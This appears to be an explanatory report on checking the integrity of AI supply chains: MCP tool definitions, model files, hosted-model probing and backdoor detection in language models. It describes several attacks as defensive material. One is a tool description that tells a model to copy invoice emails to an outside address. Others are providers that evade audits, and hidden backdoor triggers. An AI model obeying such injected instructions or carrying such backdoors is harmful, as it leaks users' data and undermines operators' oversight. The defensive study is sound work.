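The company can avoid relying on the volunteer by downloading the signed original, verifying it and quantizing it on its own machine. It can then test the quantized file and record its hash. This takes more storage and computing power, and the server still has to check the file against that hash when loading it.

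## How does continuous integrity checking work?

Continuous integrity checking compares a component with an approved record whenever the component, or what people know about it, could have changed. If the comparison fails, the system blocks the component, disconnects it or reverts to an earlier version. "Dynamic supply-chain integrity checks" means the same thing, though neither term has a standard definition. A nightly scan that only produces a report does not qualify, because a malicious component would keep running until somebody read the report.

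### The procedure

1. **Inventory.** The company lists every component that its systems actually run, including packages that other packages require, and the machines that run them.
2. **Approved state.** For each component, a reviewer records what the company accepted. For the base model this is the revision, file hashes and signer. For the email tool it is the full description, the values the tool accepts and the server's address.
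3. **Trigger.** An event starts a new check.
4. **Comparison.** Software compares the component's current state with the approved one, or compares the inventory with new information.
5. **Decision.** A rule written in advance determines whether to allow the component, hold it for review or block it.
6. **Response.** After a block, the company restores the last approved version if it has one, then searches for other systems that used the component.

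| Trigger | Example | What the software compares |
|---|---|---|
| Load | A server starts the base model | The hash of the file it is about to load, with the approved hash |
| Update | A new version of a Python package appears | Its publisher, provenance, age and scan results, with the company's rules |
| Tool connection | The assistant connects to the email tool's server | The current description, accepted values and address, with the approved copy |
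| New advisory | Researchers report a malicious version | The reported names, versions and hashes, with the inventory |
| Timer | Every night at two o'clock | Stored files and running systems, with the inventory and approved hashes |

A company needs several triggers because each one misses some changes. A server that loaded its model in January and has not restarted since will not repeat the load check, so only an advisory or a timer can prompt the company to withdraw that model. A timer alone would let the server load a replaced file between checks.

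The approved record should change only when a reviewer accepts a new state. If each day's component instead becomes the reference for the next day's check, an attacker could exploit this, as *MCP-38* describes, by changing a tool in small steps, none of which raises an alarm, until the tool has become malicious. Comparing the tool with the last version that a person approved would show all the steps together.

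### Example: the email tool's description changes

Suppose the email tool runs on a remote server and its approved description reads "Sends an email to the recipients given". One morning the server's operator adds a sentence that tells the model to copy messages about invoices to an outside address for archiving. The check would run as follows:

1. The assistant's client connects to the server and requests the list of tools.
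2. Before passing anything to the model, the client arranges the description and the accepted values in a fixed order and computes their hash. The fixed order prevents a harmless rearrangement from changing the hash.
3. The hash differs from the approved one, so the client hides the tool from the model, refuses any calls to it and alerts a reviewer.
4. The reviewer compares the old and new text side by side and rejects the change.
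5. The company has no copy of a remote tool to restore, so it disconnects the tool and cancels the credential that the tool used to send mail.
6. Staff search the inventory for other assistants connected to the same server, and search the mail logs for messages sent since the last successful comparison.

The client has to make the comparison before the model reads the description. It has to do this at connection and again whenever the MCP server announces a changed list of tools, which can happen in the middle of a session (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026, *SchemaCaps*).

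The comparison would have missed a change made only to the server's code. The company would have to rely on noticing that the tool behaved differently, or on limited permissions, to protect against such a change.

### Comparing tool definitions

Most clients do not make this comparison. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight MCP clients and scanners and found none that requested new approval when an approved tool began accepting a wider range of inputs, though they could not determine the behaviour of two. The editor VS Code, for example, keeps an approval as long as the tool's identifier stays the same. A development kit from the company Vercel can flag any change, but developers have to turn the check on.

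Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose building the comparison into MCP. Under their Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, the publisher signs a definition that contains the tool's description, accepted inputs, version number and permissions. The client then follows these rules:

- If the signature is invalid, it rejects the tool.
- If the version number is the same as the approved one, it compares the hashes and requests new approval if the content has changed.
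- If the version is newer, it requests approval.
- If the version is older, it logs a warning and applies the company's policy.

The last rule is meant to stop an attacker from bringing back an old version with a known flaw. The published pseudo-code does not prevent this, because it logs a warning and then stores the older version as the approved one. A company using the design would have to add a step that rejects the older version.

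ETDI protects well against an outsider who alters a definition without the publisher's key. However, a publisher who turns malicious can sign a new definition, and the user then has to recognise the danger when the client requests approval. Bhatt and colleagues describe a wallpaper tool that starts searching the user's documents for financial information while still calling itself version 1.0. They suggest including a hash of the server's interface description in the signed definition. That would expose a change to the interface, but the wallpaper tool could steal documents without changing its interface. The paper reports no measurements of how many attacks the design catches or how users respond to the approval requests.

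#### How often would users have to approve changes?

Ameur and colleagues measured this burden across 604 releases of 39 MCP server packages, published between January 2025 and September 2026. They counted how many times different rules would have required users to reapprove a tool.

| Rule for requesting new approval | Requests | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the description or accepted inputs | 2,004 | Changed code behind the same definition |
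| Any change to the accepted inputs | 1,197 | The above, and changed descriptions |
| Only if the tool might accept something new (*SchemaCaps*) | 645 | The above, and changes that only narrow the inputs |
| Only if old requests would stop working | 617 | Changed code, changed descriptions and most new powers |

The last two rules produce almost the same number of requests, but they catch different changes. Version 0.1.35 of Desktop Commander, a tool that lets an agent run commands on a computer, added an option to choose which program interprets them. All the old requests still worked, so a compatibility check would have accepted the update. But a company that had written its safety rules for one interpreter could no longer rely on them. Similarly, an email tool could add an optional field for hidden recipients without breaking anything.

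The *SchemaCaps* rule catches both of these cases but ignores a change to the description alone, so it would have missed the archiving instruction. Because descriptions can carry attacks, the strictest of the four rules is the safest for a company's email tool. It is also the most tiring for reviewers, because it produced 2,004 requests from 565 updates, an average of about 3.5 per update overall and more than eight for third-party servers. People who get that many requests may stop reading them. Grouping all the changes from one update into a single review would cut the total to 565 at most.

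These counts do not represent MCP servers in general, because the researchers chose official reference servers and some of the most downloaded third-party ones. A few packages also account for many of the changes. For example, one update to a phone-automation server added two inputs to each of 37 tools.

### Protection against old and frozen metadata

An attacker who controls a mirror site or a network connection can do harm with genuine files that have valid signatures. In a rollback attack, the attacker delivers an older signed version that has a known flaw. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps delivering an outdated signed list of files, so the company never learns about a security fix.

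The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for software updates, addresses this by having the publisher or registry sign information about how recent the files are. It divides the work among four roles, each with its own keys:

| Role | What it signs |
|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that each role may use |
| Targets | The names, sizes and hashes of the available files |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current targets lists |
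| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest |

The company's software first downloads the timestamp file. It rejects the file if the signature is invalid, the expiry date has passed or the version number is lower than the last one it accepted. It then checks the snapshot against the timestamp, the targets list against the snapshot, and finally the downloaded component against the hash in the targets list.

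A rollback fails because the software stores the version numbers it has already received. A freeze can last only until the timestamp expires. If each timestamp is valid for one day, an attacker who replays an old one can hide an update for a day at most, provided the company's clock is right.

Separate keys also limit what a thief can do. The timestamp key has to be available to an automated system because it is used so often. Someone who steals only that key can prolong a freeze but cannot approve a malicious file. The root keys can stay offline, and the specification lets a registry require signatures from several people before the root file changes. Losing the targets key is more dangerous because its holder decides which files count as genuine. If an automated release system holds that key, an attacker who takes over the system can get malware signed, much as LiteLLM's release system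 signed a malicious version in October 2026.

### Monitoring signature logs

A publisher can detect some misuse of its identity by monitoring the public logs that record signatures. A monitoring program finds new entries made under that identity and compares them with the publisher's list of planned releases. An entry that matches no planned release suggests that somebody else signed it.

The publishing accounts must not be able to change the list of planned releases. Otherwise, an attacker who had stolen those accounts could add the malicious release to the list before publishing it.

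Users of a component can monitor the same log. The company could watch it for new signatures by its base model's publisher and hold any update that the publisher hasn't announced elsewhere. But an attacker who uploads a package without signing it leaves no entry in the log, so the company also needs to reject unsigned releases from a publisher that normally signs them.

### Matching the inventory to new advisories

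A security advisory identifies a component found to be malicious or flawed. When the public record for postmark-mcp appeared on 26 September 2025, a company with an up-to-date inventory could have searched it for the package's name and blocked every copy within minutes.

Matching by name and version works fairly well for software packages. It is harder for models, because a fine-tuned or compressed copy usually has a new name and always has a new hash. The inventory therefore has to record which model each copy came from. It should also keep past records, because a malicious package that was on a machine for two days last month would not appear in today's inventory, but may have stolen passwords that still work.

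Once staff find a match, they need to know what the component did, but system logs often show only part of this. In *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks*, Tan, Brierley and colleagues (2026) re-created seven attacks, including one that used a backdoored model, on monitored computers. They tried to reconstruct the main steps of each attack, such as installation, download and data theft, from the logs. The best single source for each attack recovered 39% of the expected steps, and all sources together recovered 48%.

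The 48% is a lower bound because the researchers used cautious rules. When they examined 14 missing steps by hand, they found clear evidence of 10 in the raw logs. All 31 steps in categories such as entry, execution and exfiltration left known signs of an attack, but only 6 of the 16 steps did where the attacker explored the system, collected files or took credentials. A company may be able to confirm that data left a machine without learning which data, so it is safer to replace every credential the component could have read.

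### Waiting before installing a new version

A company can also refuse new versions until they are a set number of days old. This gives registries, security companies and other users time to discover an attack. The table applies two waiting periods to attacks described earlier.

| Malicious release | Time until removal or public report | One-day wait | Seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes | Long enough | Long enough |
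| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Long enough | Long enough |
| telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | Long enough | Long enough |
| torchtriton, December 2022 | About 5 days | Too short | Long enough |
| postmark-mcp 1.0.16, September 2025 | 8 days | Too short | Too short |

Even a short wait would have avoided the three fastest attacks. A seven-day wait for postmark-mcp would have ended on 24 September 2025, one day before Koi's report. The table probably makes waiting look better than it is, because it can include only attacks that somebody discovered.

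If everybody waited to install new packages, some malware might not be found. A user discovered the March attack on LiteLLM only because the malware crashed his computer. But security companies also scan new packages automatically, without needing a business to install them first, and they reportedly detected the October version within six minutes.

The bigger drawback is that the seven-day wait also delays security fixes. A published fix often shows attackers where the flaw is, and they then have up to seven days to exploit it on the company's systems. The company can exempt updates that repair a known flaw in a version it uses, but it should rely on an independent advisory to identify them, because attackers can describe their own malware as an urgent fix.

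A waiting period does not help with a hosted model or remote tool, since the operator's changes take effect at once.

### How long does a malicious component stay in use?

The exposure window is the time between a component becoming malicious and the company blocking or removing it. If the company checks at fixed intervals, the average window depends on the time T between checks, the probability d that one check detects the problem, and the time r needed to respond.

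Suppose the component turns malicious at a random moment. The next check is on average half an interval away:

mean time to the first check = T/2

If each check has the same independent chance d of success, detection takes 1/d checks on average. The first has already been counted, and each further check adds a full interval:

mean time from the first check to detection = (1/d − 1) × T

Adding these two times and the response time gives:

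mean exposure window = T(1/d − 1/2) + r

With daily checks (T = 24 hours) and an immediate response (r = 0), the mean is 12 hours if every check succeeds and 36 hours if half of them do. A check that succeeds half the time but runs every six hours has a mean of 9 hours, which is shorter than the 12 hours for a perfect daily check.

Responding quickly to a detection can matter more than scanning often. More frequent scanning would have done little against LiteLLM's malicious October release, which apparently spent most of its time on PyPI after security companies had detected it.

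#### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that missed detections are independent, which is often false. A scanner that misses a malicious file today will usually miss it tomorrow unless somebody updates the scanner. If a scanner always recognises half of all attacks and never recognises the other half, its average success rate is 50% and the formula gives a mean window of 36 hours. That figure is wrong because half of the attacks stay in place indefinitely.

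It also assumes that the attacker doesn't know when the checks run. Someone who makes the change immediately after a check has a full interval before the next one, which raises the mean to T/d + r. With daily checks, T/d is 24 hours at d = 1 and 48 hours at d = 0.5. The operator of a remote tool could avoid detection for even longer by restoring the harmless description just before each check.

#### Checking before every use

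With a blocking check, the software verifies a component before each use and refuses to continue if the check fails. If the check never missed a malicious component, it would stop a malicious email tool before the first message was sent. An equally reliable check that ran every 24 hours would let the tool operate for 12 hours on average, during which an assistant sending ten emails an hour would send 120.

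For an imperfect blocking check, the number of harmful uses it lets through is a better measure than hours. Under the same assumption of independence, a check that succeeds with probability d lets through an average of 1/d − 1 harmful uses before it blocks one, so a check that succeeds half the time lets through one on average. This applies only to changes the check can recognise.

The software also has to check exactly what it is about to use. If it checks a file and then opens it again, an attacker with access to the machine may be able to replace the file in between. Reusing earlier results creates a similar gap. For example, *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (Ferdman and Nikiforakis, 2025) describes a system that checks the scripts and other files that web pages load from third parties. The system stores each decision for a while to save time, so an attacker who changes a file during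 that period may get it past the check. The system can reduce this gap by cancelling stored decisions when new information arrives.

### False alarms and automatic blocking

As with model files, most alerts about updates can be false even if the scanner is accurate. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a company receives 10,000 updates in a year, of which 5 are malicious. Its scanner detects 95% of malicious updates and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

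5 × 95% = 4.75, or about 5 true alerts

9,995 × 1% = 99.95, or about 100 false alerts

Only about one alert in 21 is real. If each alert takes half an hour to review, the company spends roughly 52 hours a year on them. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 10 false alerts, and one alert in three would be real.

A scanner's accuracy at finding weaknesses doesn't carry over to finding deliberate attacks, which are much rarer. Kraishan checked 294 of his MCP scanner's findings by hand and judged 165 (56%) correct. For command injection, a flaw that lets outsiders run commands, only 7 of 42 were correct. If the same scanner searched for deliberate attacks, an even smaller share of its findings would probably be correct.

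The checking equipment can also cause false alarms. In *ProbeID*, one tool appeared to have changed its behaviour because of a change on the computer measuring it.

Blocking can still be automatic, but the response should depend on how strong the evidence is and how much disruption the block would cause. Holding back a suspicious update usually causes little disruption because the old version keeps working, while shutting down a component that employees are using may stop their work.

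| Finding | What it establishes | Reasonable automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| The hash differs from the approved one | The file changed | Refuse to load it and use the approved copy |
| A confirmed advisory names this version | Others have found it malicious | Stop it and search for affected systems |
| A tool's description changed | The text changed, perhaps harmlessly | Suspend the tool until a person reviews it |
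| A scanner flags a new update | The update may be malicious | Hold the update and keep the current version |
| The update metadata has expired | The company may be missing updates | Keep the approved copy, accept no updates and alert staff |

A second source of evidence can remove many false alarms. Tan and colleagues first searched their logs for periods with suspicious installations or downloads, and found all seven attacks along with 74 harmless periods. When they also required signs of later stages of an attack, they still found all seven attacks but only 21 harmless periods. These signs appear only after the component has started to do damage, so this method suits investigations better than a check before installation.

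In the staged introduction that So and colleagues recommend, their system first records which files a website uses, then reports violations without acting on them, and starts blocking only after administrators have corrected the rules. This lets the company measure its own false-alarm rate before it blocks anything.

### How much does checking cost?

The available measurements suggest that simple checks are cheap, but they come from prototypes that perform quite different tasks.

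| Source | What the researchers tested | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ameur and colleagues | A program between an agent and a local MCP server, on a small two-core computer | 0.47 milliseconds per tool call and 1.1 per tool list |
| So and colleagues | Simulated use on 394 websites, each visited 30 times per test condition | 250 to 400 milliseconds on a typical first page load, little on later ones |
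| *Atlas* | Recording and checking the fine-tuning of two language models | Less than 8% extra training time |

An employee would not notice a half-millisecond delay before the assistant sends an email. The delay is longer when a tool changes and the program must check whether the tool accepts anything new. In the tests by Ameur and colleagues, this check typically took 22 milliseconds, but the slowest took 10.5 seconds, and the prototype held back other calls during that time. The check runs only once per change, so the delay would be rare.

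The results from So and colleagues concern websites, so they are only a rough guide to AI systems. But nearly all the delay occurred on the first visit, which shows why stored decisions are attractive.

*Atlas*, an Intel framework for recording how a model was made, is unrelated to MITRE ATLAS. In preliminary tests, storing earlier results and running checks in parallel cut verification time by up to half, though both models tested were far smaller than today's leading language models. Its developers warn that continuously verifying the hardware and software of every part of the training process would add considerable overhead, and suggest full checks at critical stages with lighter ones in between.

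Reading the file is likely to be the slowest part of checking a large model. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each occupies 140 gigabytes. If a server can read and hash one gigabyte per second, a full check takes 140 seconds. That may be acceptable for a server that restarts once a month, but not for a service that starts new copies of the model whenever demand rises.

Ahi, Agrawal and Valizadeh (2026), in *Introducing the LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI) for Trustworthy AI*, describe a prototype that verifies a model's hash, signature and training record before loading it, and stops if any check fails. They claim that this adds negligible overhead when the model answers questions, but give no measurement. The claim is plausible because the checks finish before the model loads. They concede that hashing very large files can delay startup unless the software verifies parts of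 the file in parallel.

None of these measurements includes the time people spend reviewing changes. For a company with many agent tools, that time could easily cost more than the computing.

### What if attackers compromise the checking system?

A checking system is an attractive target because other systems rely on its decisions and it often has access to many of them. Attackers apparently reached LiteLLM in March 2026 through Trivy, a security scanner. An attacker could also replace the approved hashes, suppress the alerts or shut the checker down.

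Research prototypes mostly assume that this problem won't arise. *Atlas* trusts the services that keep and verify its records. As So and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker who compromises any main part of their system, including its database, can effectively disable it.

Errors in the checker can have the same effect as an attack. Ameur and colleagues tested their rule on 600 artificial changes to tool definitions, of which 330 gave a tool new powers. The version they submitted for peer review silently accepted 27 of those 330. After they corrected two mistakes, the rule accepted none in that test or a second one, but it also requested approval for 46% of the changes that gave a tool no new powers.

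#### Limiting what the checker can do

If the company isolates its scanner from its software publishing credentials, a malicious scanner can give false results but cannot publish malware under the company's name.

The approved records should be on a different system from the components, and the accounts that install updates should not be able to edit the records. Requiring two people to approve a change does not help if an attacker can easily obtain both identities, as LiteLLM's attacker did in October.

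#### Making tampering visible

The prototype by Ameur and colleagues records each decision in a signed log in which every entry contains the hash of the previous one. Changing an old entry breaks the chain, and the software can also detect if someone has cut off the end of the log. The software can't detect a server that shows different tool definitions to different users, because each user's log would be consistent on its own. Users would have to compare their records to detect this, for example through a public log.

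The company can also test the checker by placing a harmless altered file where the checker should detect it. If no alert arrives, either the checker or the alert system has failed. A separate monitoring system should raise an alarm if the checker stops reporting, because a checker that an attacker has switched off would otherwise look the same as one that has found nothing.

#### What happens when the checker is unreachable?

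When a system cannot complete an integrity check, it can "fail open" and continue without checking, or "fail closed" and refuse to continue. The system by So and colleagues fails open. If a visitor's browser repeatedly fails to reach the system's server, the protection switches off so that the website keeps working. An attacker who can block that connection can therefore disable the protection. The prototype by Ahi and colleagues fails closed and will not load a model that it cannot verify, so an attacker who disrupts the check could stop the company's service.

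A company can avoid much of this choice by keeping signed copies of its approved hashes on each server. The assistant can then verify its base model and packages without a network connection and keep running the approved versions. Updates and changed tools would have to wait until the checker is back. During a long outage the company would also miss new advisories, so it should limit how long its systems may run without them.

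## Can behaviour be checked when the files cannot be, or when the files have not changed?

A company can test a model's behaviour in both cases. With a hosted model, repeated tests can show that the service has probably changed, but seldom why. With a downloaded model that already had a backdoor when its publisher signed it, the hash and signature will always match, so the company has to search for a hidden behaviour without knowing what triggers it. Current detectors find many of the backdoors researchers have planted, but a clean result doesn't prove that a model has none.

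### Probing a hosted model

A behavioural probe is a fixed test input whose answer the company compares with earlier answers. For example, the company could send its hosted model the same 25 prompts every night. Language models normally pick each token partly at random, so the answers can differ even when the model hasn't changed. The company therefore has to compare the overall pattern of many answers.

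Asking the model what it is doesn't work. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that models gave correct details, such as their size, less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction could also make other developers' models claim to be Meta's Llama.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a two-sample test, a statistical method for deciding whether two sets of samples come from the same source. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that the service and a trusted reference give each possible answer with the same probability. The reference can be a public model that the tester runs, or the same service at an earlier date. The test works as follows:

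1. The tester picks about 25 prompts, such as short Wikipedia extracts for the model to continue.
2. The tester collects about 10 answers per prompt from the service and as many from the reference.
3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, software finds the share of positions at which both have the same token.
4. It averages these shares within the reference's answers (R), within the service's answers (Q) and between the two groups (B), then computes R + Q − 2B.
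5. It shuffles the answers between the groups many times and recomputes the value. If few shuffles give a value as large as the real one, the tester rejects the null hypothesis.

Suppose two reference answers agree at 20% of positions on average, two answers from the service agree at 22%, and a reference answer and a service answer agree at 18%. The statistic is then 0.20 + 0.22 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.06. It would be close to zero if both groups of answers came from the same model. The statistic estimates the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions.

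In simulations, the test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4%. It was much worse at distinguishing 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones, a difference that most customers would accept.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered four Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those produced by Meta's published weights, including all four run by Perplexity and three run by Amazon. Some differed as much as another model's answers would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers tested, and its services all passed. The researchers say they did not share the work with any tested provider before publication.

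### Why a difference may be innocent

The 11 results show that the answers differed, but not that anyone cheated or attacked the services. The answers can change if a provider stores the weights at lower precision to save money, adds a system prompt, watermarks its output or implements a setting incorrectly.

In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this leads to false accusations. They ran the model Qwen3.5-27B in nine configurations that an honest provider of a coding agent might use, and audited it with six existing methods. Every method produced a false accusation in at least one configuration. When the provider switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, Gao and colleagues' test rejected the model every time.

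Collecting more data increases false alarms. When Lu and colleagues compared honest services with a single reference configuration, their own behavioural measures produced false alarms in 23.7% of audits with one batch of tasks and 37.0% with four. The services' settings did change the model's behaviour, and a larger sample made the change easier to detect.

Ignoring small differences isn't a good solution either, because some permitted settings changed the agent's behaviour more than replacing the model with an altered version did. The *CertClaim* method instead has the provider list its permitted configurations, and accepts the service only if one of them explains all the evidence. This cut false accusations for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.6% to 1.4%. The auditor still needs trustworthy samples from every configuration on the list.

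A dishonest provider can also use a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) scores each answer by how unlikely the claimed model would be to produce it, corrects for settings that shift all the answers together, and counts the remaining outliers. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 apparently honest services. When a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, calibrated to tolerate the same honest settings, detected none of the 10% substitutions it was tried on.

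However, *API-TAIL* almost always missed one substitute, the previous release of the claimed model, served by the developer's own platform. With long answers, the method caught this substitute at most 7% of the time, even when the substitute answered a quarter of the requests. The method also requires a copy of the claimed model's weights, so customers can't use it on a closed model.

For a closed model bought directly from its developer, the service's own past answers may be the only reference available. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) studies such comparisons using only the first token of each answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use the probabilities that some services report for each token. Their test can detect a single step of fine-tuning, and they estimate that it costs a thousandth as much as existing methods.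 But Cai and colleagues found in March 2025 that four of 11 providers, including Anthropic and Amazon, did not report these probabilities.

Frequent testing also produces chance alarms. A nightly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year. If the company repeats each failed test with fresh samples and the two results are independent, the number falls to about one. Repetition doesn't remove alarms caused by a real but harmless change, so the company still has to ask the provider what changed.

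Probes may sometimes detect tampering even if they never contain the trigger. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on programming examples and detected the change more than half the time from its continuations of Wikipedia text. Adding a backdoor might also change a model's output on unrelated text, but they didn't test that.

### Providers that recognise the test

A provider that recognises a probe can send it to the genuine model and send everything else to a cheaper one. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) distinguishes providers that ignore testing, those that recognise known probes, and those that try to imitate the genuine model's answers to any similar question.

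*AgentProv* (2026) tested imitation by training a small model to copy a larger one's choice of tools on 48 types of probe. The small model passed on those types but failed on 12 it had not seen. A company should therefore keep its probes private and replace them regularly. It can record the service's answers to several hundred prompts when it approves the service, then repeat a different group of those prompts each month and compare the answers.

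Even a clear mismatch may not reveal which model the provider is using. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of resellers that don't disclose where they get model access, reports evidence of substitution only when the answers match another specific model. The researchers identified 17 such services and directly audited 24 endpoints, the addresses customers send requests to.

### Attested execution

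A provider can let customers verify its software with attested execution, which uses a protected environment built into the processor. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a system that combines Intel processors with NVIDIA graphics processors. A customer would use it roughly as follows:

1. The provider starts a virtual machine, and the hardware measures the software it loads. The measurement works like a hash.
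2. The Intel processor signs this measurement, and the NVIDIA processor supplies a signed report on its own state. Both signatures trace back to the manufacturers' keys.
3. The customer's software verifies the signatures and compares the measurements with approved values.
4. If everything matches, the customer's software sends its requests over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected environment.

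The customer learns that genuine hardware started a particular set of software, and that the operator should be unable to read or alter the data while the software runs. The measurement identifies the model only if it covers the weights, or if the measured software checks their hash before loading them. The customer also needs a trustworthy approved value to compare with the measurement, so the provider has to publish its software or let an independent auditor examine it.

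Attestation proves nothing about how the developer trained the model, so a model with a backdoor can still run with a valid attestation.

The slowdown depends heavily on configuration. On NVIDIA's B200 processors, Asad and Grunseid measured about 1% to 3% fewer tokens per second with well-configured software, but 30% to 40% fewer with some standard configurations. Each command to the graphics processor takes about 12 microseconds longer because it crosses an encrypted channel, so software that sends hundreds of small commands for every token slows down badly. Grouping the commands avoids most of the delay. Training on eight processors slowed by 10% to 13%.

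Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology. They measured speed and did not test whether the protection withstands attack.

According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), NVIDIA's H100 does not encrypt its main memory or the direct links between graphics processors. The next generation encrypts both. Attackers may also be able to infer secrets from how long operations take, so NVIDIA disables some precise timers in protected mode. Customers also have to trust the manufacturers, since a stolen or misused signing key could make false attestations look valid.

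Cryptographic proofs can show, without special hardware, that a provider performed a computation correctly, but they have been very slow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one answer from a small image-recognition model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a more practical form of proof-based auditing. It also points out that a provider can bill for more tokens than it used without changing the output, so probes would never detect this.

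### Why random probes rarely find a backdoor

A company with a downloaded model has the weights and can run as many tests as it can afford. Suppose that one input in a million triggers the backdoor, and that staff would recognise the harmful answer. The probability that 10,000 random probes include at least one trigger is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 1%

The company would need about 693,000 probes for an even chance of finding the backdoor and about 3 million for a 95% chance.

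The one-in-a-million rate is only an illustration, because the real rate depends on the trigger. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested backdoors triggered by ordinary words. One-word triggers activated the backdoor by accident on about 1% of normal queries, and triggers of four or five words did so on about 0.1%. At 0.1%, 10,000 probes would almost certainly activate the backdoor, although staff might not notice if the only sign was a slightly unusual tool call.

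An attacker can also choose a trigger that almost never occurs by chance. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which gives about 2 × 10¹⁵ possible three-token sequences, so random probing has almost no chance of finding a particular one. Practical detectors therefore look for other signs of a backdoor.

### How backdoor detectors work

Microsoft's scanner exploits the fact that models memorise some of their training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models can reveal the poisoned examples used to create them. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner works in three stages:

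1. It prompts the model with markers from its chat template, which can make the model repeat memorised text.
2. It searches this text for fragments that could be triggers.
3. It scores each fragment for signs of a backdoor. With a real trigger, the model concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its answer becomes much more predictable.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. Staff can confirm a positive result by entering the suspected trigger and reading the model's answer.

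Other detectors examine different evidence. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) analyses how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. Linear probes are simple classifiers whose inputs are the numbers a model computes internally while processing an input.

*SpecGuard* (2026) works while the model is in use. Some services speed up a large model by having a small one draft the next few tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. If a trigger makes the large model behave strangely, the large model rejects more of the draft. Nobody has to find the trigger in advance, but the method can fail if the small model has the same backdoor.

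| Method | Backdoors detected | False alarms | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 models with a fixed harmful response | None of 13 clean models | The model has memorised a fairly fixed trigger |
| Analysis of fine-tuned weights | All those in the study | 2 of 6 clean models at first, none after a correction | Suitable clean models are available for comparison |
| *SpecGuard* | All but 0.3% or less of triggered queries stood out from normal ones | Mostly on short, harmless answers | The small model is clean |
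| Linear probes | Near-perfect separation of triggered and normal inputs | No separate rate reported | The backdoor resembles those in the experiments |

The figures for Microsoft's scanner and the linear probes come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Microsoft tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and the weight analysis used small models such as GPT-2, so neither result covers the largest current models.

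The samples are also small. If Microsoft's scanner wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, it would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13 tested. A low false-alarm rate can also be fragile, as in the weight analysis. Both of its false alarms came from clean models that the researchers had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. For one family of models, the alarm threshold depended on a single clean model.

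Detectors work less well when the trigger or the harmful behaviour varies. Microsoft's scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models that wrote insecure code. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that respond to a topic or writing style, and others that need several words in different parts of the prompt. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor triggered by obsessive interest in a fictional series. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. This experiment tested a single backdoor and did not use Microsoft's full scanner, but it suggests that memorised text may reveal little about this kind of trigger.

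A company also needs to test a model again after fine-tuning it. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained models that passed standard tests of safety, privacy and honesty. After one fine-tuning step on harmless data, the models answered harmful requests, revealed information they were supposed to have forgotten, and gave dishonest answers.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors may not solve the problem completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor that approves any application after a tiny change, such as to the last digits of the requested amount.

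One of their constructions uses digital signatures. The altered model checks whether some small details of the input form a valid signature. If they do, it gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise it behaves like the original model. The bank can send it any number of applications, but finding one that the two models treat differently would require forging a signature. The proof assumes that the signature scheme is secure and that the tester can only query the model, so it does not cover someone who examines the weights, where the signature check might be visible.

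A second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It works on some simple models that start from random numbers. The attacker replaces these with chosen numbers that look random, then runs the normal training procedure on the correct data. Telling the chosen numbers from random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. For one type of model, this is the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, whose difficulty is based on the difficulty of problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). For another, it is finding a weak hidden pattern in noisy data.

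#### What the proofs mean for practical detectors

If these assumptions hold, no efficient detector can find every possible backdoor, so a clean scan can't guarantee that a model from an untrusted developer is safe.

The proofs cover specific ways of building a backdoor, not every backdoor. The signature construction works on any classifier, but it hides the backdoor only from testers who can't see inside the model. The stronger construction covers two simple types of model, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not extend it to large language models. Detectors can still catch attackers who use ordinary methods, as the experiments above show.

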